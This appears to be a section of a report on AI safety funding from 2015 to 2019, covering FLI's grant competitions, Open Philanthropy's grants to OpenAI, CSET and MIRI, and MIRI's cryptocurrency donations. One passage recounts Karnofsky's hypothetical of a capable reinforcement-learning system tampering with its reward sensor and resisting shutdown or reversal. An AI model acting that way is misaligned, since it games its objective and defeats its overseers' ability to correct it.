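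On the advice of its first-round reviewers, FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The original call had set a minimum of about that amount. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, including three of at least $98,000. Small grants let FLI support more teams, but they made the long application less worthwhile for established laboratories. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, but they did not withdraw.

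Open Philanthropy suspected that the budget limits had driven away some strong proposals from leading institutions. It thought the limits might also help explain why deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was under-represented among the winners. The only project title that mentions deep networks is that of Fuxin Li's $121,642 project at Georgia Tech on predicting when such a network will be wrong.

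By 2017 Open Philanthropy was also more worried that researchers could relabel existing projects as AI safety, receive grants and continue much as before. Such grants would count towards the field's funding without adding much new safety research. Open Philanthropy did not say how many of FLI's projects it suspected of this, so the total cannot be adjusted for it.

Open Philanthropy's programme officer Daniel Dewey thought four of the projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition. It probably would not have funded the six policy and strategy projects. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar or hour, and Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would have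 been somewhat likely to pursue similar work anyway. Two more went to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme, which Open Philanthropy later funded directly.

Thirteen good prospects out of 37 would be a reasonable result for the first grant competition in a new field. But Dewey had low confidence in these judgements because he had not studied the projects in depth. He was also not an outside reviewer, since he had helped FLI run the competition, and FLI's staff read the review before Open Philanthropy published it.

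The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) credited the grantees with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. These counts show that the teams were active, but they are weak evidence of how much the grants changed. FLI included workshops that grantees only attended, and a relabelled existing project could produce as many papers as a new one. The paper count also seems to have barely changed in FLI's later publicity. In July 2018 its co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna credited the first round with "over 40 papers", although most of the projects had been running for almost three years by then.

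Open Philanthropy gave more weight to the effect on researchers in neighbouring fields, who now had a reason to think about safety and could see it as a legitimate subject. It pointed to a workshop that one grantee, Jacob Steinhardt, held at a leading machine learning conference in 2016 with support from Open Philanthropy's grant to FLI. Russell also persuaded the National Science Foundation, the main US government funder of basic research, to include language similar to FLI's in one of its own calls for proposals. An NSF official had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter, so the change may owe more to the conference than to the grants. Open Philanthropy thought its own money had added relatively little to these wider benefits, since the competition would have gone ahead without it. Lempel still thought Open Philanthropy's participation had been worth the grant, but was less sure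 that it had been worth his time.

### The 2018 round

FLI opened a second competition in December 2017. The first had covered almost any research on making AI safer or more beneficial. This time, FLI wanted work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks, or learn to do so. FLI explained in its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) that the field now had more researchers and funders, but that many of them concentrated on systems closer to those already in use.

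In its new rules, FLI warned applicants that it would reject existing research programmes relabelled to fit the competition, and would refuse to renew any it had funded by mistake. A committee would review every multi-year grant annually and could end, reduce or increase it. Open Philanthropy had raised the problem of relabelling in its review eight months earlier, but FLI did not connect the new rules with that review.

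Competition was stiffer than in 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report*, 181 teams asked for $47 million and ten received awards, a success rate of about one in 18, compared with one in eight in the first round. FLI gave fewer but larger grants than in 2015. The ten awards ranged from $78,289 to $276,000, with a median of about $222,000. They add up to $2,000,036, which agrees with FLI's figure of $2 million.

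Allan Dafoe at Yale and Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University received the two largest awards, $276,000 each. Dafoe's was for research on AI governance, and Hutter's was for a mathematical study of how to control a theoretical, universally capable AI. The Anh Han at Teesside University in England received $224,747 to model what would make competing developers keep safety agreements during a race to build advanced AI. Dafoe's and Han's awards, both for work on governance and strategy, made up a quarter of the money. Two winners from 2015, Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford, received grants again.

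### What happened to the rest of the $10 million?

Both rounds drew on Musk's original $10 million pledge, according to *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018). The 2018 awards were therefore not a new gift, and adding them to a total that already counts the whole pledge in 2015 would count the same money twice.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Awards listed in 2015 | $6,704,830 |
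| Less Open Philanthropy's contribution | −$1,186,000 |
| Musk's part of the 2015 awards | $5,518,830 |
| Awards listed in 2018 | $2,000,036 |
| Musk's money in listed awards | $7,518,866 |
| Rest of the $10 million | $2,481,134 |

About $480,000 of the remainder is the difference between the $6 million available for the first round and Musk's share of the awards. The other $2 million is what was left of the $4 million that FLI had kept back in 2015 for later work, after it awarded half of that in 2018. If FLI used the whole $6 million in the first round, the remainder falls to $2 million. If it paid out only $6.5 million in that round, including Open Philanthropy's money, the remainder rises to about $2.7 million.

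Running the competition accounts for very little of this. Volunteers did most of FLI's administration, and peer review took at most 2% of FLI's $2.9 million spending in 2015, or less than $60,000.

FLI's tax returns are not enough to establish what the gift paid for, partly because FLI planned to make the grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Money granted this way might never appear in FLI's own accounts, and that seems to have happened in 2015. According to FLI's annual report, 89% of that year's $2.9 million, or about $2.6 million, went to research grants, but ProPublica lists total expenses of only $1.7 million. At least $900,000 of the grants therefore probably came from outside FLI's accounts.

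FLI's tax return for 2018 lists expenses of $2.99 million, which matches the $3 million it reported spending that year. Its expenses then fell to $1.28 million in 2019 and $0.47 million in 2020. The total for those two years, $1.75 million for all of FLI's work, is too small to include another $2.5 million of grants. Any further awards before 2021 would have had to come mostly from the donor-advised fund.

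The remaining money may have stayed in that fund or gone to other FLI projects, or Musk may never have paid it. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page now describes his contribution as seed funding for the grants programme, but doesn't give an amount or explain what happened to the remainder. For the period before 2020, the $10 million is therefore the amount Musk promised, and the award lists link $7.5 million of it to named research projects.

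## What did Open Philanthropy fund from 2015 to 2019?

Open Philanthropy committed at least $111 million to reducing the risks of advanced AI from 2015 to 2019. OpenAI received $30 million of this in 2017, and Georgetown University received $55 million in 2019 to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The other grants were much smaller and paid mostly for technical research at universities and small nonprofits.

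The money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, paid most of the grants that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended.

### Why AI risk became a priority in 2016

Before 2016, Open Philanthropy had briefly studied AI risk and helped fund FLI's first grant competition. In May 2016 its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* assessed it by the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause: importance, neglectedness (how little others were doing about a problem) and tractability (how much difference more work could make).

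His argument that the cause was important concerned "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought, with moderate confidence, that there was at least a 10% chance of someone developing it within 20 years, and he was highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. He expected the effects to be good on the whole, but thought they could be catastrophic if someone used the technology to seize power or cause mass harm, or if a system caused an accident by pursuing the wrong goal.

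Karnofsky illustrated the second danger with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A system that plays a video game can raise its reward only by playing better. A far more capable system acting in the real world might alter the sensor that reports the reward, then try to stop people from switching the system off or reversing the change. This would correctly solve the mathematical problem its designers had set, but it would not be what they wanted. The behaviour might not appear until the system was already very capable.

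Karnofsky did not think such a catastrophe was likely, since he expected people to take precautions. He argued from expected value, under which a small probability can justify a large effort if the stakes are high enough. He chose a 20-year horizon because philanthropy often takes a long time to have an effect, especially when it supports the growth of new fields and institutions. If he had thought there was almost no chance of transformative AI within 20 years, he would still have made it a focus area, but with a lower priority.

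Karnofsky considered the field neglected because only a few organisations focused on these risks, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. By then, Musk was focusing his time and significant funding on OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder working on the problem at a similar scale.

His main doubt had been tractability. He had given weight to the argument that future AI would be so different from current systems that present research would be useless. He changed his mind because the argument was weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and because conversations with researchers had convinced him that there were useful technical problems to work on regardless of when it arrived. He also warned that the new programme could do harm, for example by attracting alarmist press coverage that led to badly designed regulation.

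For 2016, Open Philanthropy mainly committed senior staff time, which Karnofsky described as scarcer than money. He was not sure it would find any very large grants to make that year. Ten months later, Open Philanthropy announced the $30 million grant to OpenAI.

### How Open Philanthropy decided on a grant

A named staff member, called the grant investigator, usually handled each proposal. Daniel Dewey investigated many of the technical grants, Nick Beckstead investigated the 2017 grant to MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser investigated the CSET grant. Open Philanthropy then published a page explaining its reasons for the grant. The investigator usually reviewed this page but did not write it, and the recipient's staff also often reviewed it before publication.

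Open Philanthropy called its approach "hits-based giving", which means accepting that many grants will achieve little if a few achieve a great deal. The approach is less tolerant of grants that might do harm. A later post, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, explains this with two imaginary grants of $1 million each:

- The first has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected benefit is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000.
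- The second has a 40% chance of doing nothing, a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000.

Both grants have the same chance of a large success, but the second is worth half as much. Open Philanthropy faced this problem more often in AI policy than in technical research. For example, it could not tell whether stricter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the danger or move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. It was therefore cautious about paying for campaigns and preferred to fund research, training and advice.

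Some grants followed a different procedure. A committee that advised on support for organisations connected with effective altruism set the size of MIRI's 2019 grant by combining its members' judgements, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. The funder also labelled some small awards "discretionary", including $100,000 for AI Impacts in 2018, according to Longterm Wiki, a website that reproduces Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions.

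### The grants

The table lists 19 grants for work on AI risk. Each amount is the full commitment, counted in the year of the award. A dash means that the database entry doesn't give the grant's length.

| Year | Recipient | Commitment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI, for its first grant competition | $1,186,000 | Varied by project |
| 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | 5 years |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | — |
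| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| 2017 | Mila, Montreal | $2,400,000 | 4 years |
| 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | — |
| 2017 | Stanford University (Percy Liang) | $1,337,600 | — |
| 2017 | BERI, for work with CHAI | $403,890 | — |
| 2018 | AI Fellowship, seven students | $1,245,000 | 5 years |
| 2018 | Ought | $525,000 | 1–3 years |
| 2018 | Scholarships for two AI researchers | $159,000 | 2 years |
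| 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | 2 years |
| 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 | 5 years |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years |
| 2019 | AI Fellowship, eight students | $2,325,000 | 5 years |
| 2019 | UC Berkeley (Jacob Steinhardt) | $1,111,000 | 3 years |
| 2019 | Ought | $1,000,000 | 2 years |
| 2019 | BERI, for work with CHAI | $705,000 | Up to 2 years |
| | **Total** | **$111,491,762** | |

The total is a minimum, and the largest gap is FHI, which received general grants in 2017 and 2018 for work on several catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy guessed that less than 35% of each grant supported AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI). It did not divide the rest between technical AI research and other subjects. A search for FHI in the database would also find money unrelated to AI, such as $115,652 for biosecurity in September 2016, listed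 in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*.

The table omits 15 of the 20 AI governance grants that Open Philanthropy lists for 2015 to 2019. The omissions include FHI's general grants and awards for Allan Dafoe's governance research at Yale and Oxford, the economist Robin Hanson at George Mason University, and the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington. Six of the 15 date from 2018, so the table understates that year in particular and doesn't show that Open Philanthropy almost stopped giving.

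Totals can depend on how grants are labeled. Open Philanthropy filed its 2017 general support grant of $100,000 to FLI under global catastrophic risks, while Good Ventures listed the same grant under AI risk. Similar grants followed in 2018 ($250,000) and 2019 ($100,000), and a copy of the database saved by riceissa (2017) includes another $100,000 from 2016. Adding all four grants to the table would raise the total by 0.5%.

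Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists the cost of the AI Fellowship's first class as $1,135,000, but Open Philanthropy later put it at $1,245,000, almost 10% more. Both figures are estimates because the cost depended on future tuition fees and exchange rates.

### Research groups and students

Several of the grants went to established AI researchers. Mila, a leading centre for deep learning in Montreal, received $2.4 million over four years. Of this, $1.6 million went to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Université de Montréal and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The grant helped make up for the under-representation of deep learning in FLI's first competition.

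Open Philanthropy gave $1,337,600 to Percy Liang at Stanford. It gave $1,111,000 to Jacob Steinhardt, a grantee in FLI's first competition, after he became a professor at Berkeley. Steinhardt planned to fund students working on robustness (whether a system stays reliable in unfamiliar conditions), how systems can learn people's values, and how to combine different people's preferences, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*.

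Open Philanthropy's technical programme centred on Berkeley. CHAI's founding grant, Steinhardt's award and the two BERI grants total $7.8 million. BERI used its money to give CHAI help that was hard to arrange through the university. Good Ventures explained that BERI had already provided web development and help with events, and that the 2017 grant of $403,890 was for more contractors and part-time staff. MIRI, also based in Berkeley, received $6.9 million in three grants. These awards make up 55% of the listed money that did not go to OpenAI or CSET.

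Ought was a new nonprofit that wanted to use machine learning to help people think. It studied ways to divide a hard question into smaller parts that separate people or machines could work on. This mattered for AI safety because people might be able to check an AI system's reasoning in small steps even if they could not judge its final answer. According to Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Open Philanthropy's first grant, together with one from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, was meant to let Ought hire up to three people. Open Philanthropy's grant would last one to three years, depending on how fast Ought hired. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $1 million over two years.

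The AI Fellowship funded PhD students. Open Philanthropy chose seven from more than 180 applicants in 2018 and eight from more than 175 in 2019. The 2019 class cost an average of $290,000 per student over five years.

Fellows could decide which research would most improve the effects of AI, so the whole sum does not clearly count as AI safety funding under a narrow definition. Smitha Milli at Berkeley studied how a system can learn what people want when they behave irrationally. Aidan Gomez at Oxford was looking for ways to enlarge neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the numbers that a network learns, which could make AI more powerful without making it safer. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, the fellowship also aimed to create a community of young researchers who cared about AI's long-term effects.

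### OpenAI and the board seat

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement, which it announced in March 2017. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join its board. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work. At the time, most of that work aimed to advance AI itself, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017).

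Karnofsky and one other board member were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), close study of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It thought the money alone would probably do some good, but not enough to justify the grant.

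Open Philanthropy expected AI safety work to matter most at organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers, so it wanted to be close to them. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met this description. It reasoned that such organisations could give safety researchers good jobs and make their field respectable, and would probably influence public policy if transformative AI came near.

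Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers, so it explained its reasons. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than organisations that only studied the risks. It also considered plans more than ten years ahead unreliable, so a close relationship with a leading laboratory might be more useful than any single line of research. OpenAI had other large sources of money, so even $10 million a year would not make it too dependent on Open Philanthropy.

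When OpenAI started, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, but might also increase them if some discoveries needed to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI had since published material closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It still expected some might emerge, and saw the differences as a reason to work together. It also disclosed close personal ties between Karnofsky and people at OpenAI.

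In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017), a blogger who wrote about philanthropy, counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The 2015 and 2016 grants in the table are consistent with this, as they total $7.2 million, less than a quarter of the OpenAI grant. Hoffman argued that if the money was not important to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, which he took to be public approval from a funder known for its concern about AI risk.

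A commenter on the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* said the attitude of OpenAI's Sam Altman was closer to "hey would you like to join in on this?" than to selling a seat to raise money he badly needed. The commenter also said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it was hard to know what would have happened without him.

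Hoffman and the commenter agree that OpenAI did not depend on the money, but they disagree about what each side gained. The grant did not create OpenAI, which was already more than a year old, but the approval Hoffman describes could have helped it recruit people who cared about safety, whether or not it needed the $30 million.

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. It would ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. This test was reasonable but hard for outsiders to apply, since board members exercise much of their influence in private conversations.

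It is also uncertain how much of the $30 million counts as support for AI safety. Open Philanthropy later guessed that 35% to 90% of it, or $10.5 million to $27 million, had effectively supported AI governance. That would leave $3 million to $19.5 million for everything else OpenAI did, including technical safety research and the development of more capable AI.

### CSET and the $55 million grant

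The largest grant created the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a commitment of $55 million over five years. CSET would study the security effects of new technologies, beginning with AI, and give nonpartisan advice to the US government and others.

The founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology was Jason Matheny, who had led the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about his reputation. It valued his unusual combination of government experience and concern about the risks of technology. His founding team included former staff of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon, as well as Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy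 analyst.

Open Philanthropy expected governments to intervene in AI more often as the technology advanced. Government decisions about funding and regulation could do great good or great harm, depending on details that nobody could yet foresee. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted officials to have good advisers before they made those decisions.

Open Philanthropy was especially worried that national security officials thought too much about staying ahead of other countries. It drew on *Technology Roulette*, a report by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, which argued that technological superiority is not the same as security. A country can lead in AI and still suffer an accident with its own systems. Its lead can also frighten a rival into rushing out an unsafe system or striking first. Open Philanthropy hoped CSET would help officials take these dangers seriously.

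CSET's main aims were to follow technological developments around the world, write reports and briefings with practical options for policymakers, and train people for important policy jobs. Much of this was less directly concerned with extreme risks than the work of MIRI or CHAI. Open Philanthropy estimated that more than 90% of the grant supported AI governance. That figure does not measure how much of CSET's work was about catastrophe, because Open Philanthropy's governance programme also funded work on immediate problems if it thought the work would improve the long-term outcome.

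Unlike the OpenAI grant, the CSET grant came with no announced board seat. Open Philanthropy relied on Matheny's leadership and said it would need to reconsider its support for CSET's plans if he left. It also worried that useful advice might be impossible while the risks were so poorly understood. CSET might also encourage regulation too early by drawing attention to AI and security, though Open Philanthropy trusted it to be careful.

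The grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment to get started. Open Philanthropy also pointed out that, even with this grant, it gave less each year to AI risk than to global health or scientific research. It gave CSET two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, bringing its total commitment to about $102 million.

### How much was left for technical research?

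CSET and OpenAI received $85 million, or 76% of the listed commitments, with 49% going to CSET and 27% to OpenAI. Amounts in the table below are in millions of dollars.

| Year | All listed grants | Without OpenAI and CSET |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2016 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2017 | 39.4 | 9.4 |
| 2018 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2019 | 62.8 | 7.8 |
| Total | 111.5 | 26.5 |

Adding the missing grants would lower OpenAI and CSET's 76% share to 65% if those grants totaled $20 million. The share would fall below half only if they exceeded $58 million, which is more than twice the total of all the other listed grants.

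The $26.5 million that went elsewhere includes the UCLA and AI Impacts grants, which paid for governance and strategy. Removing them leaves $24.9 million for technical research and the training of researchers, an average of about $5 million a year. This total slightly overstates funding for technical work because FLI's competition also supported law, economics and education, but it excludes technical research at FHI and OpenAI's safety research.

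The annual totals also depend on how the CSET grant is dated. It was awarded in January 2019, but Open Philanthropy included it in its review of 2018. Moving it to 2018 would raise that year's total from $2.0 million to $57.0 million and cut the 2019 total from $62.8 million to $7.8 million. January 2019 is the better date for a record of commitments, but Open Philanthropy evidently made the decision as part of its 2018 work.

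### The typical grant

The median of the 19 listed grants is $1.2 million, but the two largest awards raise the mean to $5.9 million. Without those two, the mean is $1.6 million and the median barely changes. A typical grant could support a professor's students or a very small nonprofit for a few years.

Even the median may overstate how much individual people received, because each class of the AI Fellowship counts as one grant, although one class had seven students and the next had eight. If each fellow counted separately, most of the awards in the table would be below $300,000.

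### Was there a trend?

In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Vasco Grilo (2022) looked for a trend in a larger set of 107 grants awarded from 2015 to 2021. Grilo adjusted the amounts for inflation and fitted a straight line to the seven annual totals. The line rose by $9.34 million a year, and extending it gave forecasts of $105 million for 2025 and $170 million for 2030.

Only three grants in the downloadable version of Open Philanthropy's database had AI risk as their focus area, so Grilo used the categories on the website. His forecasts imply an average of about $31 million a year and a total of about $216 million over the seven years. The mean across his 107 grants is about $2 million, much lower than the mean in the table above, because his set includes many more small awards.

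Grilo reported 90% confidence that annual giving had grown, which he calculated by subtracting the p-value of 0.114 from one. This misinterprets the p-value, which means that if there were no underlying trend and the usual statistical assumptions held, a slope at least this far from zero would appear about 11% of the time. The slope's standard error of $4.88 million gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million a year.

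The slope also depends heavily on CSET. When a line is fitted to seven consecutive years, grants in the middle year, 2018, do not affect the slope. Grants after 2018 raise it and grants before 2018 lower it, with a larger effect the further they are from 2018. A $28 million grant would add $1 million a year to the slope if made in 2019, and $3 million a year if made in 2021.

By this calculation, the first grant to CSET added about $2 million a year to Grilo's slope, and the two grants to CSET in 2021 added another $5 million a year. Without CSET, the slope would be about $2.3 million a year instead of $9.34 million. If the first CSET grant were moved to 2018, the slope would fall to $7.4 million a year, even though total funding would be the same.

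Individual grants show even less of a pattern. Grilo found that their average size fell by about $257,000 a year, but the date explained only 0.4% of the variation in size. After a reader questioned his method, he tested the grant sizes and found that they were consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which most values are fairly small and a few are very large, but not with a normal distribution. One or two large grants can therefore determine a year's total, as the grants to OpenAI did in 2017 and to CSET in 2019.

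## How much came from individual and cryptocurrency donors from 2015 to 2019?

Individuals and other private donors gave MIRI about $10.7 million from 2015 to 2018, at least $3.6 million of it in cryptocurrency. In December 2017, Jaan Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI, which passed money on to other groups. As with Open Philanthropy's grants, the annual totals depended largely on a few large gifts, most of which were made in 2017.

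### MIRI's income from 2015 to 2018

Cryptocurrency is digital money, such as Bitcoin or Ether, that people can transfer without a bank because a shared online ledger records who owns it. MIRI is the most useful case for studying gifts from individual and cryptocurrency donors because its annual reviews list many of the largest donations and, for 2017 and 2018, the share given in cryptocurrency.

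The figures below are in millions of dollars. They come from the 2015 review by Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, and from MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), *2017 in review* (2018) and *2018 in review* (2019). "Grants" means money from Open Philanthropy, FLI, BERI and the Long-Term Future Fund, a regranting fund.

| Year | Total | Grants | Cryptocurrency | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
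| 2015 | 1.58 | 0.17 | not separated | 1.42 |
| 2016 | 2.29 | 0.58 | not separated | 1.70 |
| 2017 | 5.85 | 1.45 | 2.46 | 1.94 |
| 2018 | 5.1 | 1.93 | 1.17 | 2.0 |

The last column is mostly gifts from individuals, plus employers' matching money and donations from small foundations. The 2015 and 2016 figures also include any cryptocurrency donations, and the 2018 figure includes any BERI grant that MIRI did not mention in its review.

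Ordinary giving grew slowly, from $1.4 million to about $2 million in three years. Almost all of the jump in funding in 2017 came from cryptocurrency and Open Philanthropy's larger payment. The number of donors rose from 491 in 2015 to 571 in 2016 and 745 in 2017, then fell to 637 in 2018.

### The gifts of 2017

In May 2017 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $1.01 million in Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The next large cryptocurrency gifts came in December, during MIRI's annual fundraiser.

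MIRI had set three targets for the campaign. At $625,000 it could carry out its hiring plans for 2018, at $850,000 those for 2019 as well, and at $1.25 million it could hire about twice as fast. MIRI (2017) left large one-time gifts out of its calculations because it thought relying on them was unwise. By the end of the month it had raised $2,504,625, double the highest target. MIRI counted 358 donors when the campaign closed, but MIRI (2018) gave the count as 341 four weeks later.

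| Source of the December money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin, in Ether | $763,970 | 31% |
| Christian Calderon, in Bitcoin | $367,575 | 15% |
| Three poker players' matching money, in Bitcoin | $300,000 | 12% |
| BERI | $100,000 | 4% |
| Marius van Voorden, in cryptocurrency | $59,251 | 2% |
| 42 donors of $5,000–$50,000 | $631,595 | 25% |
| 75 donors of $500–$5,000 | $113,556 | 5% |
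| Everyone else | $168,678 | 7% |

The five named sources supplied 64% of the money. Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave more than all the donors in the $500 to $50,000 range combined. MIRI's annual review lists his gift as $764,970, which is $1,000 more than the amount in the fundraiser announcement, so one of them is probably a typo.

The matching money came from the professional poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley. They at first promised to match donations to MIRI and nine other charities dollar for dollar, up to $1 million in total. The limit had risen to $2 million by late December, with a cap of $300,000 for MIRI. Raising for Effective Giving, a charity that encourages poker players to donate, helped run the challenge.

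MIRI's supporters reached the cap within two weeks, so gifts later in the month were not matched. It is unclear how much the match added to charitable giving overall, since the players might have donated the money anyway. MIRI still received a large gift, worth $295,899 in Bitcoin according to the annual review.

MIRI said that 66% of the December total, or about $1.65 million, arrived in cryptocurrency. Adding the May gift gives $2.66 million for those two months. This is roughly $200,000 more than the whole-year figure in MIRI's annual review, which was about 42% of $5,849,500, or $2.46 million. MIRI did not explain the difference, but it was still processing gifts when it announced the December result, so it may have recorded some of them in 2018.

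Either figure is about twice the $1.25 million that Open Philanthropy paid MIRI in 2017. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, but its payment was 21% of MIRI's income that year. The cryptocurrency alone would have covered MIRI's 2017 spending of just under $2.1 million.

Nearly all of the cryptocurrency came from very few people. By the annual review's figures, the May gift and the gifts from Buterin, Calderon and the poker players add up to $2.44 million. Hundreds of other supporters gave to MIRI in 2017, but hardly any gave large amounts of cryptocurrency.

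### Why people gave cryptocurrency

The main reason was the rise in cryptocurrency prices during 2017. Ether went from about $8 to about $750 over the year, and Bitcoin went from about $1,000 to about $14,000, after peaking close to $20,000 in December. People who had bought early or helped to create a currency now had far more money to give. Some of them already knew about MIRI through the online communities of programmers that had supported it before 2015.

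US tax law gave cryptocurrency donors a reason to donate the currency itself. The Internal Revenue Service treats cryptocurrency as property, like shares. An owner who sells it at a profit owes capital gains tax, but an owner who gives it to a public charity does not, and the charity pays no tax when it sells.

Suppose a donor bought Ether for $10,000 several years ago and it is now worth $100,000. If she sells it, a 20% federal tax on her $90,000 profit costs her $18,000, which leaves $82,000 to give. If she donates the Ether directly, the charity receives the full $100,000. She can also deduct $100,000 from her taxable income instead of $82,000, within annual limits.

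Donors can take the full deduction only if they have owned the currency for more than a year. If the donor had bought it ten months before donating it, she could deduct only the $10,000 she paid. The rule therefore favoured people who had bought before the boom over those who bought during 2017.

Tallinn gave in cryptocurrency for a similar reason. He told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in it, and that converting it to cash would have meant an unnecessary tax bill and a smaller gift. He was explaining his donations to Faculty, a London AI company to which he gave 350 Ether in January 2018, then worth about $434,000. The money paid for research on problems such as bias and lack of transparency in current systems. Tallinn thought the work might also make more advanced AI safer, but most of it falls outside the narrow scope.

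Some of MIRI's largest cryptocurrency donors lived outside the United States, so US tax rules cannot explain all of these gifts. Donors outside the United States gave 42% of MIRI's money in 2017, up from 20% in 2016. Without the $1.01 million gift in May 2017, their share would have been 25%, so MIRI evidently counted that donor as international. In 2018 a Canadian whom MIRI called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2" gave $1.02 million through a fund that offered Canadian supporters a tax benefit.

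A change in US tax law may also have affected the timing of the December gifts. From 2018, Congress nearly doubled the standard deduction, the amount that taxpayers can subtract from their income without listing their expenses. Many people would no longer save tax by listing their donations, so they had a reason to give before the end of 2017. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reported that some supporters had adjusted the size and timing of their gifts because of the change. It also noted that MIRI had tended to advise donors to give sooner rather than later, which could have brought some donations forward to 2017 and 2018.

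### Should a charity sell or hold?

A charity that receives cryptocurrency can fix the gift's value in dollars by selling it immediately. If the charity waits, it takes on the price risk that the donor had carried.

Buterin's 2017 gift to MIRI was worth $763,970. If MIRI had kept all of it in Ether, it would have been worth roughly $130,000 at the end of 2018, when the price of Ether was about $130, and more than $4 million at the time of Buterin's next large gift in 2021, when the price was about $4,170. A charity that needs the money for next year's salaries cannot easily wait to see whether the price will rise.

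Faculty kept most of Tallinn's gift. It sold about $144,000 worth of Ether between March 2019 and March 2020. The currency was also difficult to record. Faculty's accountants had to look for someone who knew how to handle it, then listed it as an intangible asset, so a large fall in price would appear as a loss in the company's accounts but a rise would not appear at all. These rules applied to a British company and do not show how American charities recorded their gifts, but they do show that a balance sheet can understate what an organisation owns.

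MIRI had already faced this problem in 2013, when Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the payments company Ripple, gave it $526,316, most or all of it in Ripple's own currency. Changes in that currency's price could explain part of MIRI's gain on asset sales that year and its loss in 2014.

### Did the surge last?

MIRI's fundraisers returned to their earlier size within two years.

| Year | Campaign | Raised | Donors |
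|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Summer | $632,011 | 263 |
| 2015 | Winter | $328,148 | 175 |
| 2016 | Autumn | $595,947 | 251 |
| 2017 | December | $2,504,625 | 358 |
| 2018 | Late November and December | $951,817 | 348 |
| 2019 | December | $601,120 | Over 259 |

The 2015 and 2016 amounts are MIRI's later figures, which can differ from those in its first announcements. For example, MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) put the winter 2015 campaign at $351,298, about $23,000 more than the later figure. The donor counts come from the first announcements. Adding the two counts for 2015 would probably count some people twice, because they gave to both campaigns.

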